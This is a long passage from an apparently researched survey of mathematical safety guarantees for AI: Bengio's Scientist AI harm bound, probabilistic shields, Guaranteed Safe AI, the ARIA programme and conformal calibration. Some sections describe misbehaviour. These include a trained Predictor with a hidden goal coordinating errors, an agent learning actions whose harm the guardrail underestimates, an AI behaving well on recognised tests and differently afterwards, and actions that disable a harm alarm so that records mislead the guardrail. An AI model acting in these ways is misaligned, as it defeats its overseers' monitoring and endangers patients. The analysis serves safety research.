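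A finite C_bad is not enough either. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous at the start, and training raises that share by a factor of a million, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### Why the authors expect both factors to be small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to a number of initially healthy users. To cause it, the Predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the true share, whether or not the errors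 are independent.

This matters because errors in the same network often have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in 100 can't recognise slow emotional manipulation. It might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that reason, and the dangerous share would then be 1%. The authors reply that such systematic mistakes would raise the Predictor's loss, because they would conflict with other things it has to get right, such as paraphrases and logical consequences of the same statements. But R_shell is the largest share in any band, so moving the flawed Predictors to a band with a higher loss doesn't reduce it. A refined bound in the appendix avoids this problem by weighting each band by how often training leads there.

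The appendix also offers a geometric argument that doesn't require independent errors. It represents each Predictor's deviation from the posterior as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each possible query. Suppose m of these dimensions matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, then on average a fraction m/d of a Predictor's squared deviation lies in those m dimensions, and much larger fractions are extremely rare.

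For instance, if d = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, the average fraction is 1%. The appendix's formula limits the chance of a fraction above 50% to about e^(−807,000), and the chance of a fraction above 2% to about e^(−1,957). Both limits are tiny, but training can raise them. The authors expect the logarithm of that increase to be on the order of m, which here could mean a factor of e^10,000. The first limit would still be tiny, but the second would exceed 1 and become useless. The argument therefore depends on how concentrated a Predictor's errors must be before it becomes dangerous, and nobody has established this for a real harm.

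The equal-likelihood assumption is also doubtful. The authors note that harmful errors could be common within a band if they lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that separates dangerous Predictors from harmless ones with the same loss. Training may still favour some networks over others in the same band because of features such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss. This would favour dangerous Predictors only if those features happened to correlate with danger. The paper suggests comparing networks with matching losses to see whether such features predict which ones are dangerous.

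### Hidden goals and unmeasured factors

Training might produce a network that contains a goal-seeking process, even if the network was never rewarded for consequences. Bengio and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever causes the errors. A hidden goal can do harm only through a pattern of wrong answers, and they argue that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long-running plan harder to sustain, and the Explainer has to express its reasoning in statements people can read.

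However, the claim about rarity concerns random networks, whereas a goal-seeking process would come from training. One goal could coordinate 10,000 errors as easily as ten. If training favours planners over other networks with the same loss, and some planners have harmful goals, C_bad could be enormous. This would be an accidental correlation in the paper's terms, but the paper contains no proof that it is weak.

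A hidden goal might not show up in the loss either, since the loss is an average over queries. The paper requires training to give safety-relevant queries some minimum weight. If that weight is 1% of the total and the Predictor misjudges one in a thousand of those queries, the errors affect only 0.001% of the total weight. The Explainer may also miss beliefs that the network can't express in words, and the paper doesn't claim to have solved this part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

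The paper acknowledges that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. It proposes training many networks and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little, because a search of a million networks can't distinguish a dangerous share of one in a billion from one of 10^(−20,000). Sampling methods from statistical physics may help explore the low-loss bands, but the paper accepts that such searches can't certify safety without a structural argument.

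### Safe relative to what the data show

Even a Predictor with zero loss can contribute to harm. If the second patient does take the medicine that blocks clearance, the guardrail still releases the forecast at κ = 1, and the doctor gives the full dose. The theorem does not rule this out, because its measure of danger is the posterior. Bengio and colleagues' argument excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes due to missing data.

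This also qualifies LawZero's public statement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Accuracy here means closeness to the posterior, which may rest on poor data. The conclusion that safety improves with accuracy comes from the separate result about the limit, not from the theorem, whose bound is the same at every step of training.

### Agents built on the Predictor

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post about the 2025 proposal, objects that a system without goals can still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the job. The guardrail could block such an answer if the Predictor foresaw the harm.

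The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, so an AI that doesn't experiment will fall behind those that do. A commenter replied that the system could learn a lot from the order of events and from the causal language people use. The author answered that this would make it an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding software gather information through searches and other tools. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could estimate how much an experiment would reveal, and an agent built on it could then choose experiments that were informative and safe.

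The Predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program can list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and take the one with the highest probability. Bengio presents this as a route to useful agents, but warns that if developers train the part that chooses actions separately from the guardrail, that part could learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. He calls a fully adversarial contest between the two hopeless for the guardrail.

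His plan is to use one network for both tasks and to avoid optimising actions where its estimates of harm are uncertain. He said in the interview that similar mathematics could give an agent built this way a similar guarantee. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents to future work. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several. For instance, if an agent proposed a software patch, the Predictor would estimate whether the patch would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Other software would control the agent's permissions, and independent checks or a human could still stop the patch.

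### Planned experiments

In the 80,000 Hours interview, before the 2026 paper appeared, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare their honesty and capability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also take larger existing models and train them further with the Scientist AI's objective and rewritten data, to see whether deception falls as this training continues. The second method is much cheaper than training a large model from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to it because the guarantee requires a random starting network.

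The team had already found that most of the open-weight models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything. Bengio suspects that these models had overfitted the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training therefore wouldn't show that the method had made a model less capable, so the team needed another way to measure any loss of capability.

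## Capping risk with a known model or with calibration data

The Scientist AI's theorem depends on two factors that nobody can yet measure. The harm-bound paper uses many theories because it lacks a known model. The researchers in this section claim a cap only where they can calculate the risk from a single model they already trust, or measure it on past cases without a model. Their guarantees are much easier to compute, but they hold only where the model is right or new cases resemble the old ones.

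### Shields

If an agent's designers know its Markov decision process, including the probability of each next state, software can calculate how likely each action is to lead to a bad state and block the riskiest actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues built such a filter, called a probabilistic shield, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). It blocks these actions while the agent learns by trial and error.

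For example, a robot cart in a hospital can take one of three routes. On each, it may meet a trolley coming the other way and have to either reverse or keep going. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Chance of meeting a trolley | Collision if the cart reverses | Collision if it presses on | Risk with the best later choice | Risk with the worst later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide corridor | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
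| Narrow corridor | 10% | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Loading bay | 40% | 5% | 40% | 2% | 16% |

The software works backwards from the possible collisions. In the narrow corridor, reversing is the safer response to a trolley, so entering the corridor carries a risk of 10% × 5% = 0.5%.

Jansen and colleagues set the limit relative to the safest action available. An action passes if

s × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

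where s is a strictness factor between 0 and 1. If s = 1, only the safest actions pass, and if s = 0, every action does. If s = 0.1, an action can be up to ten times as risky as the safest one. The limit for the cart is then 1%, so the shield allows both corridors and blocks the loading bay.

A fixed rejection threshold, such as C = 1%, could leave the agent with no permitted action. For example, once the cart has met a trolley in the narrow corridor, the risks of reversing and continuing forward both exceed 1%. The relative rule always permits at least one action, but it doesn't cap the risk. If even the safest action has a 30% chance of ending in a collision, s = 0.1 permits every action.

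The calculation also assumes that the agent makes the safest choice at every later step, but the shield doesn't enforce this. In the narrow corridor, s = 0.1 lets the cart press on, because 40% is less than ten times 5%. A cart that always pressed on would face a 4% risk on entering the corridor, eight times the calculated figure. Jansen and colleagues mention a more conservative version that assumes the worst later choices and applies a fixed limit. Under that version, the cart could use only the wide corridor at C = 1% and would have no route at C = 0.3%.

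They tested the relative shield on Pac-Man, a game where players collect dots in a maze and lose if a ghost catches them. The table gives the share of the 300 training games that were won.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Won without a shield | Won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield looked ten moves ahead, which was too few to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player, although average scores still rose. Looking further ahead also causes problems, because errors in the model accumulate with every step and, over an endless game, the probability of getting caught is often 1 whatever the player does.

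Computation is another limit. The classic maze has about 10^50 states if each dot is tracked as present or eaten. The dots don't affect safety, so the shield could ignore them, leaving about 10^12 states. The shield for the largest maze still took about six hours to compute on a single processor core. To save time, the software treated each ghost separately and combined the risks as if they were independent.

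Even here, the researchers knew only part of the model. They knew the maze but estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting moves in smaller mazes, so the calculated risks are only as accurate as those estimates. More recent work relaxes the requirement for a known model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about shields that learn the model, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about agents that learn from existing records.

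### Guaranteed safe AI

The cart's shield combines a table of probabilities, a rule against collisions, and a program that calculates the risk of breaking the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same arrangement for advanced AI, with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier only has to establish that the AI's outputs satisfy the specification.

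The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. Weaker guarantees include a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that approaches the right value as computation increases.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At Level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 3, human experts have audited every part of it, and at Level 4 someone has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, but machine learning would probably have to produce the model for systems as complex as the world economy. Dalrymple and colleagues put Bengio's method of weighing many theories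 at Level 2, or at Level 4 if its models pass further checks.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could list the things a person might do without giving them probabilities. The verifier then has to confirm that the system is safe in each case. Suppose nobody knows how often porters push trolleys through the hospital. The cart's model would list only the two possibilities, that a trolley comes or that it doesn't, and the verifier would have to assume that one comes. If the cart makes the best choice later, the risk in the narrow corridor rises from 0.5% to 5%. At C = 1%, the verifier would reject a route that it accepted when the model included probabilities.

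The verifier can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% at each step, a plan proved safe for 100 steps is safe in reality with probability at least 0.999^100, or about 90%. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37%.

### Doubts about modelling the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Self-driving cars also operate without a proof that they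 won't crash.

Biology is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to limit the risk that a DNA synthesis machine produces something harmful. Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating several years of activity in the whole body, which has 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. No one could collect the starting data either. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

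Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that using a world model replaces the original problem with another one, showing that the model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend that time examining specific threats directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model but argues that the model does not have to be exact. For example, a model that only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature itself. The model only has to allow for everything that can really happen.

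The reply applies this to viruses. Scientists could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body. They could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The check is far more feasible than Dickson's simulation, but it only tests for cell entry. It would miss a harmful sequence inserted directly into a cell's DNA, a possibility Dickson notes.

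To catch the remaining errors, the reply proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions while the system runs. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. The main controller then only has to keep the system in states from which the backup can recover, so the verifier may need to check only a couple of steps ahead. This works if trouble develops gradually and the backup is reliable, but a single irreversible action could cause damage before the monitor detects anything.

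The two sides disagree less about where the method applies. The reply recommends it for systems that science already understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps anyone auditing the system, though the assumptions could still be false.

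### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme based on these ideas, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check its outputs against a world model.

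In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for these gatekeepers. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive soon without a dedicated project.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. The programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to open-source tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These will test whether AI can help prove that widely used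 software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

The new focus avoids much of Dickson's objection, because software is a system of symbols and a model of it can be nearly exact. It also has a precedent in an earlier American programme, where a verified operating-system core withstood sustained attacks by testers on real equipment, including a manned helicopter. But secure software only limits what a misbehaving AI can break into, and doesn't estimate how likely the AI's next action is to cause harm, as the gatekeeper was meant to do. Ammann still plans to extend the tools, as they mature, to physical systems such as energy and transport.

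### Conformal prediction

Without a good model, designers may still have past cases with known right answers. Conformal prediction uses these cases to turn an AI's guesses into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It needs no prior, and it works no matter how accurate the AI is.

Suppose a hospital robot fetches things for nurses. For each instruction, a language model proposes several possible actions and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The designers want the set to miss the right action at most 15% of the time. They proceed as follows:

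1. They collect 400 instructions and mark the right action for each. These are the calibration cases.
2. They give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k as the threshold, q.
4. For a new instruction, they keep every action whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

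With n calibration cases and an error limit of ε, the position is

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

Here (400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.28.

If the new instruction comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and in all those cases the set contains the right action. Ties can only increase this chance. The proof requires only that every ordering of the 401 cases is equally likely, so the data needn't be independent.

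### Asking when more than one option survives

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses these sets to decide when a robot should ask a human for help. Its method, KnowNo, is for robots that use a language model to plan how to follow spoken or written instructions. The robot carries out an option if it is the only one in the set, and asks for help if there is more than one.

Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot to bring the cup, and there are two on the table. The model gives the white cup a confidence of 0.45 and the blue cup 0.40. Both exceed 0.28, so the robot asks which one the nurse wants. If the nurse had asked for the blue cup, the model might have given it 0.95, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

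If the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, the robot will do the right thing at least 85% of the time on average. (A later section discusses how reliable people are in this role.) The method also aims to keep the sets small on average, so that the robot asks as little as possible. The guarantee holds even with a poor language model, but the sets are larger, so the robot asks more often.

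The 85% is an average over all the calibration files that the designers might have collected. With 400 cases, the true error rate for any one file will usually lie between about 11.5% and 18.5%. A designer who wants to be confident that the rate is below 15% for the file in use has to choose a stricter threshold.

The limit also applies to the error rate averaged over all instructions. Suppose the robot has an overall error rate of 15%, acts without asking on 30% of instructions, and makes all its errors on those. Half of its unassisted actions would then be wrong. The robot could also misunderstand every instruction from a ward that accounts for 10% of the total and still meet the limit, if it made few enough errors elsewhere. Designers can calibrate each group separately, but every group then needs its own calibration data.

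### Calibrating a guardrail

A guardrail needs a limit on how often it lets a harmful action through. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, can provide one by choosing the rejection threshold C from past cases. For each past action, the designers need the guardrail's estimate of harm and a record of whether harm followed. They then choose the highest C for which

(harmful cases that C would have allowed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

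With 400 cases and a limit of 1%, C may allow three of the harmful cases, because 4/401 is just under 1%. Allowing a fourth would make it 5/401, or about 1.2%. The designers therefore raise C as far as they can without allowing a fourth. If harm is graded from 0 to 1, they add up the severities and use the same formula.

The added 1 stands for the next action, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If the designers knew that outcome, they could choose C from all 401 cases together so that at most 1% were both harmful and allowed. By symmetry, the next action would then have at most a 1% chance of being both harmful and allowed. The actual formula uses the worst possible outcome for the next action, so it gives the same C or a lower one, and lowering C never allows more harm. The probability that the guardrail allows the next action and harm follows is therefore at most 1%, again averaged over calibration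 files.

Unlike the harm bound, this doesn't limit the risk of each action. An allowed dose might have a 60% chance of causing a bleed, if such doses are rare enough.

The records are also hard to obtain for the actions that matter most, because someone has to take an action before a record can show whether harm followed. For example, a hospital has no records of doses that no doctor would give, and it couldn't ethically give such doses to collect the data.

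### Rare harm needs many cases

Even if none of the n past cases was harmful, the formula can't certify a limit below 1/(n + 1). With 400 cases, that is about 0.25%. Certifying a limit of one in a million takes at least 999,999 cases, and the guardrail must not have allowed any harmful ones. Conformal prediction has the same minimum, because with fewer cases the position k would be beyond the end of the list.

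More direct statistics lead to a similar answer. If each case causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

After n cases without harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. For 400 cases, that is 0.75%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million cases.

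Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That evidence is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

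Such a test is impossible for a catastrophe that must never happen. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to estimate rarer risks with less data, but this produces only a forecast.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to combine measurements with a model of the system's structure. In their example, a car detects obstacles with different kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar. If a system fails only when two parts both fail, and the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. If each part handles about 3,000 cases without failing, that is enough to put a 95% upper limit of one in a thousand on its probability of failure. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million, and this takes thousands of cases instead of millions.

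The saving holds only if the two parts fail independently. If one in ten failures of the first part has a cause that also disables the second, the combined risk could be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the parts failed independently. Two guardrails built on similar language models may well share such causes, because the models were trained on much of the same text. Testing directly for shared failures would again require enough cases to observe both parts failing together.

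### When conditions change

All the guarantees from calibration data assume that the next case is comparable with the old ones. Suppose the hospital robot makes errors on 5% of clear instructions and 55% of vague ones. If 20% of the instructions in the calibration file are vague, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 15%. If new staff arrive and half of the instructions become vague, the rate doubles to 30%, even though the robot and its threshold haven't changed.

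If the designers know how the mix of instructions has changed, they can correct for it by giving vague instructions more weight in the calibration. But they can't reweight a kind of instruction that never appears in the calibration data. The robot's own confidence may not reveal the problem either.

The system can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and a safety record from before that change might no longer apply. An AI that can recognise a test could also behave well on every calibration case and then behave differently afterwards.

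Bengio warned that an agent could learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Calibration also fails in that case, because the agent's proposals are no longer a fair sample of the actions in the file, even if the patients and the hospital stay the same.

Designers can recalibrate with cases from the new conditions. A few hundred may be enough for a 15% error limit, but for a limit of one in a million they would need another million cases, and the old guarantee wouldn't cover the system while they collected them.

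## What the bounds assume about the world and about harm

A guarantee based on calibration data fails when new cases no longer resemble that data. The harm bound can still hold after such a change, but only if one of the system's theories already allows for it. The bound therefore assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. For the strong bound, the plausibility cut-off α must also be smaller than δ times that prior. The bound limits the probability of the event H that the designers define as harm, so its usefulness depends on that definition.

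### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory isn't on the list, i.i.d. data usually make the posterior concentrate on the theory closest to the truth. Distance is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the true probabilities of the observations and those the theory gives.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the conditions for a discrete list of theories: each must have a positive prior and a finite distance from the truth, and one must be closer to the truth than all the others. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much larger sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence theorem can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the closest ones. But the harm bound then limits the probability of harm under the closest theory, which may be far from the real probability.

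"Closest" refers only to what the system has observed. For example, a hospital's records might contain many blood tests but no double doses, because no doctor has ever given one.

| | Abnormal blood tests | Chance of a bleed from a double dose |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 60% |
| The 11% theory | 11% | 1% |
| The 20% theory | 20% | 60% |

If 100 of the first 1,000 tests are abnormal, the weight of the 11% theory grows about 5 × 10^15-fold relative to the 20% theory's. With equal priors, the guardrail then drops the only theory that is right about the double dose, even at the cut-off of 10^(−14) that Cohen and colleagues used in their toy example. A lower cut-off would only delay this, because the gap keeps widening with more tests. A low α protects the true theory, but not a theory that is right about harm and wrong about something else.

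The posterior may also never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows that a system choosing between two wrong theories eventually finds the better one, but may take unusually long. It also cites a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford about a classification problem with an infinite-dimensional set of theories, in which the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad theories forever, although the particular bad theory keeps changing.

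### Theories that agree about the past

A complete list still leaves a difficulty. Suppose the highest dose that anyone has given is 40 mg. One theory holds that the risk of a bleed rises steadily with the dose and would be 3% at 50 mg. Another gives the same risks up to 40 mg, but a 60% risk at any higher dose. Call them the steady theory and the threshold theory. Both give every past record the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

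weight(threshold) ÷ weight(steady) = prior(threshold) ÷ prior(steady)

If the threshold theory takes ten more bits to describe, and each bit halves the prior, it has 1/1,024 of the steady theory's weight. Another million records of doses up to 40 mg would not change this ratio.

Suppose all other theories have negligible weight. With α = 0.01, the guardrail uses only the steady theory and estimates the risk of a 50 mg dose at 3%. Lowering α to 0.0005 makes it use both theories, which raises the estimate to 60%. The data can't show which figure is right, so the decision depends on the prior and on the designers' choice of α.

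In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues exclude some theories of this kind by requiring every future event to follow a causal mechanism that also governed some past event. This rules out a theory in which the drug starts to act differently next January. It doesn't rule out the threshold theory, because that theory describes a single unchanging mechanism that nobody has tested above 40 mg. The paper also requires that the data eventually show everything about causes that can be learned from observation, but if nobody gives a dose above 40 mg, there is no effect to observe.

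### The arithmetic of small priors

The 2026 paper assumes that language, mathematics and computer code of any length can express at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues support this by pointing out that every known scientific model can be written as a program.

A complete theory must also cover the AI, since its forecasts change what doctors do. The paper therefore includes a variable for each forecast the system might release and treats the release as an outside intervention.

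Such a long list leaves each theory with a tiny prior. Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, which is only 125 characters of plain text. If each bit halves the prior, the true theory's prior is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). To keep the chance of failure to 1%, α must then be below about 10^(−303).

With a cut-off that low, the guardrail would block nearly everything. Suppose the true theory has gained nearly all the weight. A rival theory that copies it, but adds that today's dose will be fatal, has made the same predictions so far, so its weight is smaller only by a factor of 2 for each added bit. The guardrail includes this rival if the addition takes no more than about 1,006 bits, or 125 characters. That is enough to specify almost any action, so a rival theory that predicts harm from it would pass the cut-off.

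A theory of a whole hospital would take far more than 1,000 bits, since Christiano's estimate for just one human being was over 10^14 bits.

### Ways to give the truth more weight

Cohen and Hutter think the small prior is less of a problem than it looks, because letting the mentor act alone for a long time at the start gives the true hypothesis more weight.

For i.i.d. data, each observation increases the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's weight and a rival's by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. If 10% of blood tests are abnormal and a rival predicts 20%, the increase is about 0.053 bits per test, so the true theory would overcome a 1,000-bit disadvantage after roughly 19,000 tests. If the rival predicted 11%, this would take about 1.3 million tests.

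A large hospital could collect that much data. But the mentor's records are evidence only against theories that mispredict what happens after the mentor's own actions. If the threshold theory is true and the doctor never gives more than 40 mg, the steady theory keeps 1,024 times as much weight as the threshold theory, however long the doctor acts alone.

If the steady theory were the only such rival, the true theory's weight would rise to about 0.001. For a failure chance of 1%, α could then be just under 10^(−5) instead of 10^(−303). But many theories may agree with the truth about everything the mentor does, and some may be much simpler. Nobody knows how much weight the true theory would have among them, so the designers would still have to guess α.

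Bengio and colleagues suggest another approach, deriving bounds from partial theories. A partial theory might state only that another medicine blocks clearance of the drug and makes a bleed likely. Such a theory is short, and the approach might remove the need for a single correct theory of everything. Nobody has yet proved such a bound. One obstacle is that Bayes' rule compares theories by the probability they assign to all the data, and a theory about one medicine doesn't assign a probability to most of the data.

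When theories vary continuously, as exact bleed rates do, each can have a prior of zero, and then no positive α is below δ times the prior. David Freedman in the 1960s, and Persi Diaconis and Freedman in 1986, showed how hard it is to tell for which true theories the posterior converges in such cases.

The problem is smaller for smooth families of theories with a few parameters. After 10,000 patients, for example, the remaining uncertainty about a bleed rate near 10% is around 0.3 percentage points. Designers could also round the rates to a finite list, which gives each listed rate a positive prior but leaves the true rate slightly different from all of them. Either way, being close to the truth is enough only if nearby theories predict similar amounts of harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* rates these gaps as hard but tractable, because statisticians already have partial results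 on them.

### Defining harm

The harm bound works for any event that either happens or doesn't, so designers must choose which event H counts as harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm. According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it.

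This account gives odd results when something else would have caused the same damage. Suppose a doctor gives an overdose, and a nurse would have given the same overdose if the doctor hadn't. The patient is no worse off than if the doctor had not acted, so on this account the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues argue that the same puzzles arise in deciding what caused an event, and that a formal causal analysis can resolve them.

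*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead bases harm on whether the action caused the bad outcome, as the doctor's overdose did. Its definition gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and an outcome counts as harm only if its utility falls below a set default. If ordinary recovery is the default, a doctor who achieves an ordinary recovery hasn't harmed the patient, even if a better treatment existed.

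Both definitions need a causal model, which adds more theories that evidence can't tell apart. Suppose that 2% of treated patients and 2% of untreated patients bleed in a randomised trial. One theory is that the drug has no effect on bleeding. Another is that it causes a bleed in 2% of patients and prevents one in a different 2%. No patient can be both treated and untreated, so the trial can't rule out either theory. Yet the drug harms one patient in 50 under the second theory and nobody under the first.

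A guardrail that used either definition of harm to individuals would have to consider the second theory if it was plausible. The Scientist AI's guardrail does not have to, because it compares the overall probability of a bleed in the two cases, which is 2% in both.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) states the causal account of harm in terms of an AI's internal model. The resulting measure is the harm the AI expects from a decision, so an AI with a wrong model can do serious damage while its expected harm is zero.

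### Harm stated in ordinary language

In practice, designers will probably describe harm in words, such as "the patient suffers a serious bleed". Bengio and colleagues consider it impractical for people to label enough examples of such a rule. They propose that the system learn to translate the words into formal events and give each possible translation a probability. Each theory then includes an interpretation of the rule and a description of the world.

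Suppose the system gives 70% weight to reading "serious bleed" as a bleed that requires a transfusion, and 30% to reading it as any bleed that requires treatment. A proposed dose has a 1% chance of causing the first kind and an 8% chance of causing the second. The weighted average is 3.1%, so a guardrail that averages over readings allows the dose at C = 5%. The strong bound is 8%, so a guardrail that uses it blocks the dose.

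The Scientist AI averages over possible readings of "harm", so a reading under which an action is dangerous raises its estimate of the probability of harm only in proportion to that reading's weight. The 2026 paper therefore requires the Predictor not to confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data justify it.

Designers may also choose the wrong event. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and don't try to resolve it. They grant that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. An agent that searches for rewarding actions will tend to find harmful ones that H doesn't cover. If H is a bleed within a day of the dose, and the agent earns rewards for short hospital stays, it might choose a drug that gets patients home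 quickly and makes them bleed on the second day.

The paper argues that H doesn't need to be perfect for its purposes, because H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Training gives the Predictor no reason to look for gaps in H. This argument is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but much weaker for an agent built on the Predictor, because the agent searches for actions that achieve a goal, and some of the best may lie in those gaps.

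### Harm that happens and harm that someone records

A system usually learns about harm from records, which people or machines can get wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what H means. H is a bleed in the occurrence theory and a recorded bleed in the record theory.

As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value and the occurrence theory gains no advantage.

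Suppose an action disables the bleed alarm, so the records show no bleeds. The system then gives ten patients a dose that causes a bleed 60% of the time. For each patient, the entry "no bleed" has a probability of 40% under the occurrence theory and nearly 100% under the record theory. Ten such entries reduce the occurrence theory's weight relative to the record theory's by a factor of about 10,000, and the system becomes confident that the dose is safe.

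The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the true theory is whichever one generates the data. After the tampering, that is the record theory, so the harm bound limits only the probability of recorded harm.

The proposed solution is to prevent the first act of tampering. As α approaches 0, the guardrail becomes almost certain to consult both theories for as long as the records have never failed. If tampering also counts as harm under the occurrence theory, that theory assigns a high probability of harm to any action that would disable the alarm. The guardrail uses the highest probability, so it blocks the action.

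This protects only records that are still intact. If an accident or an outsider disables the alarm, the occurrence theory can lose so much weight that the guardrail no longer uses it. The occurrence theory must also predict that an action would disable the alarm, which may be hard if the effect is indirect.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

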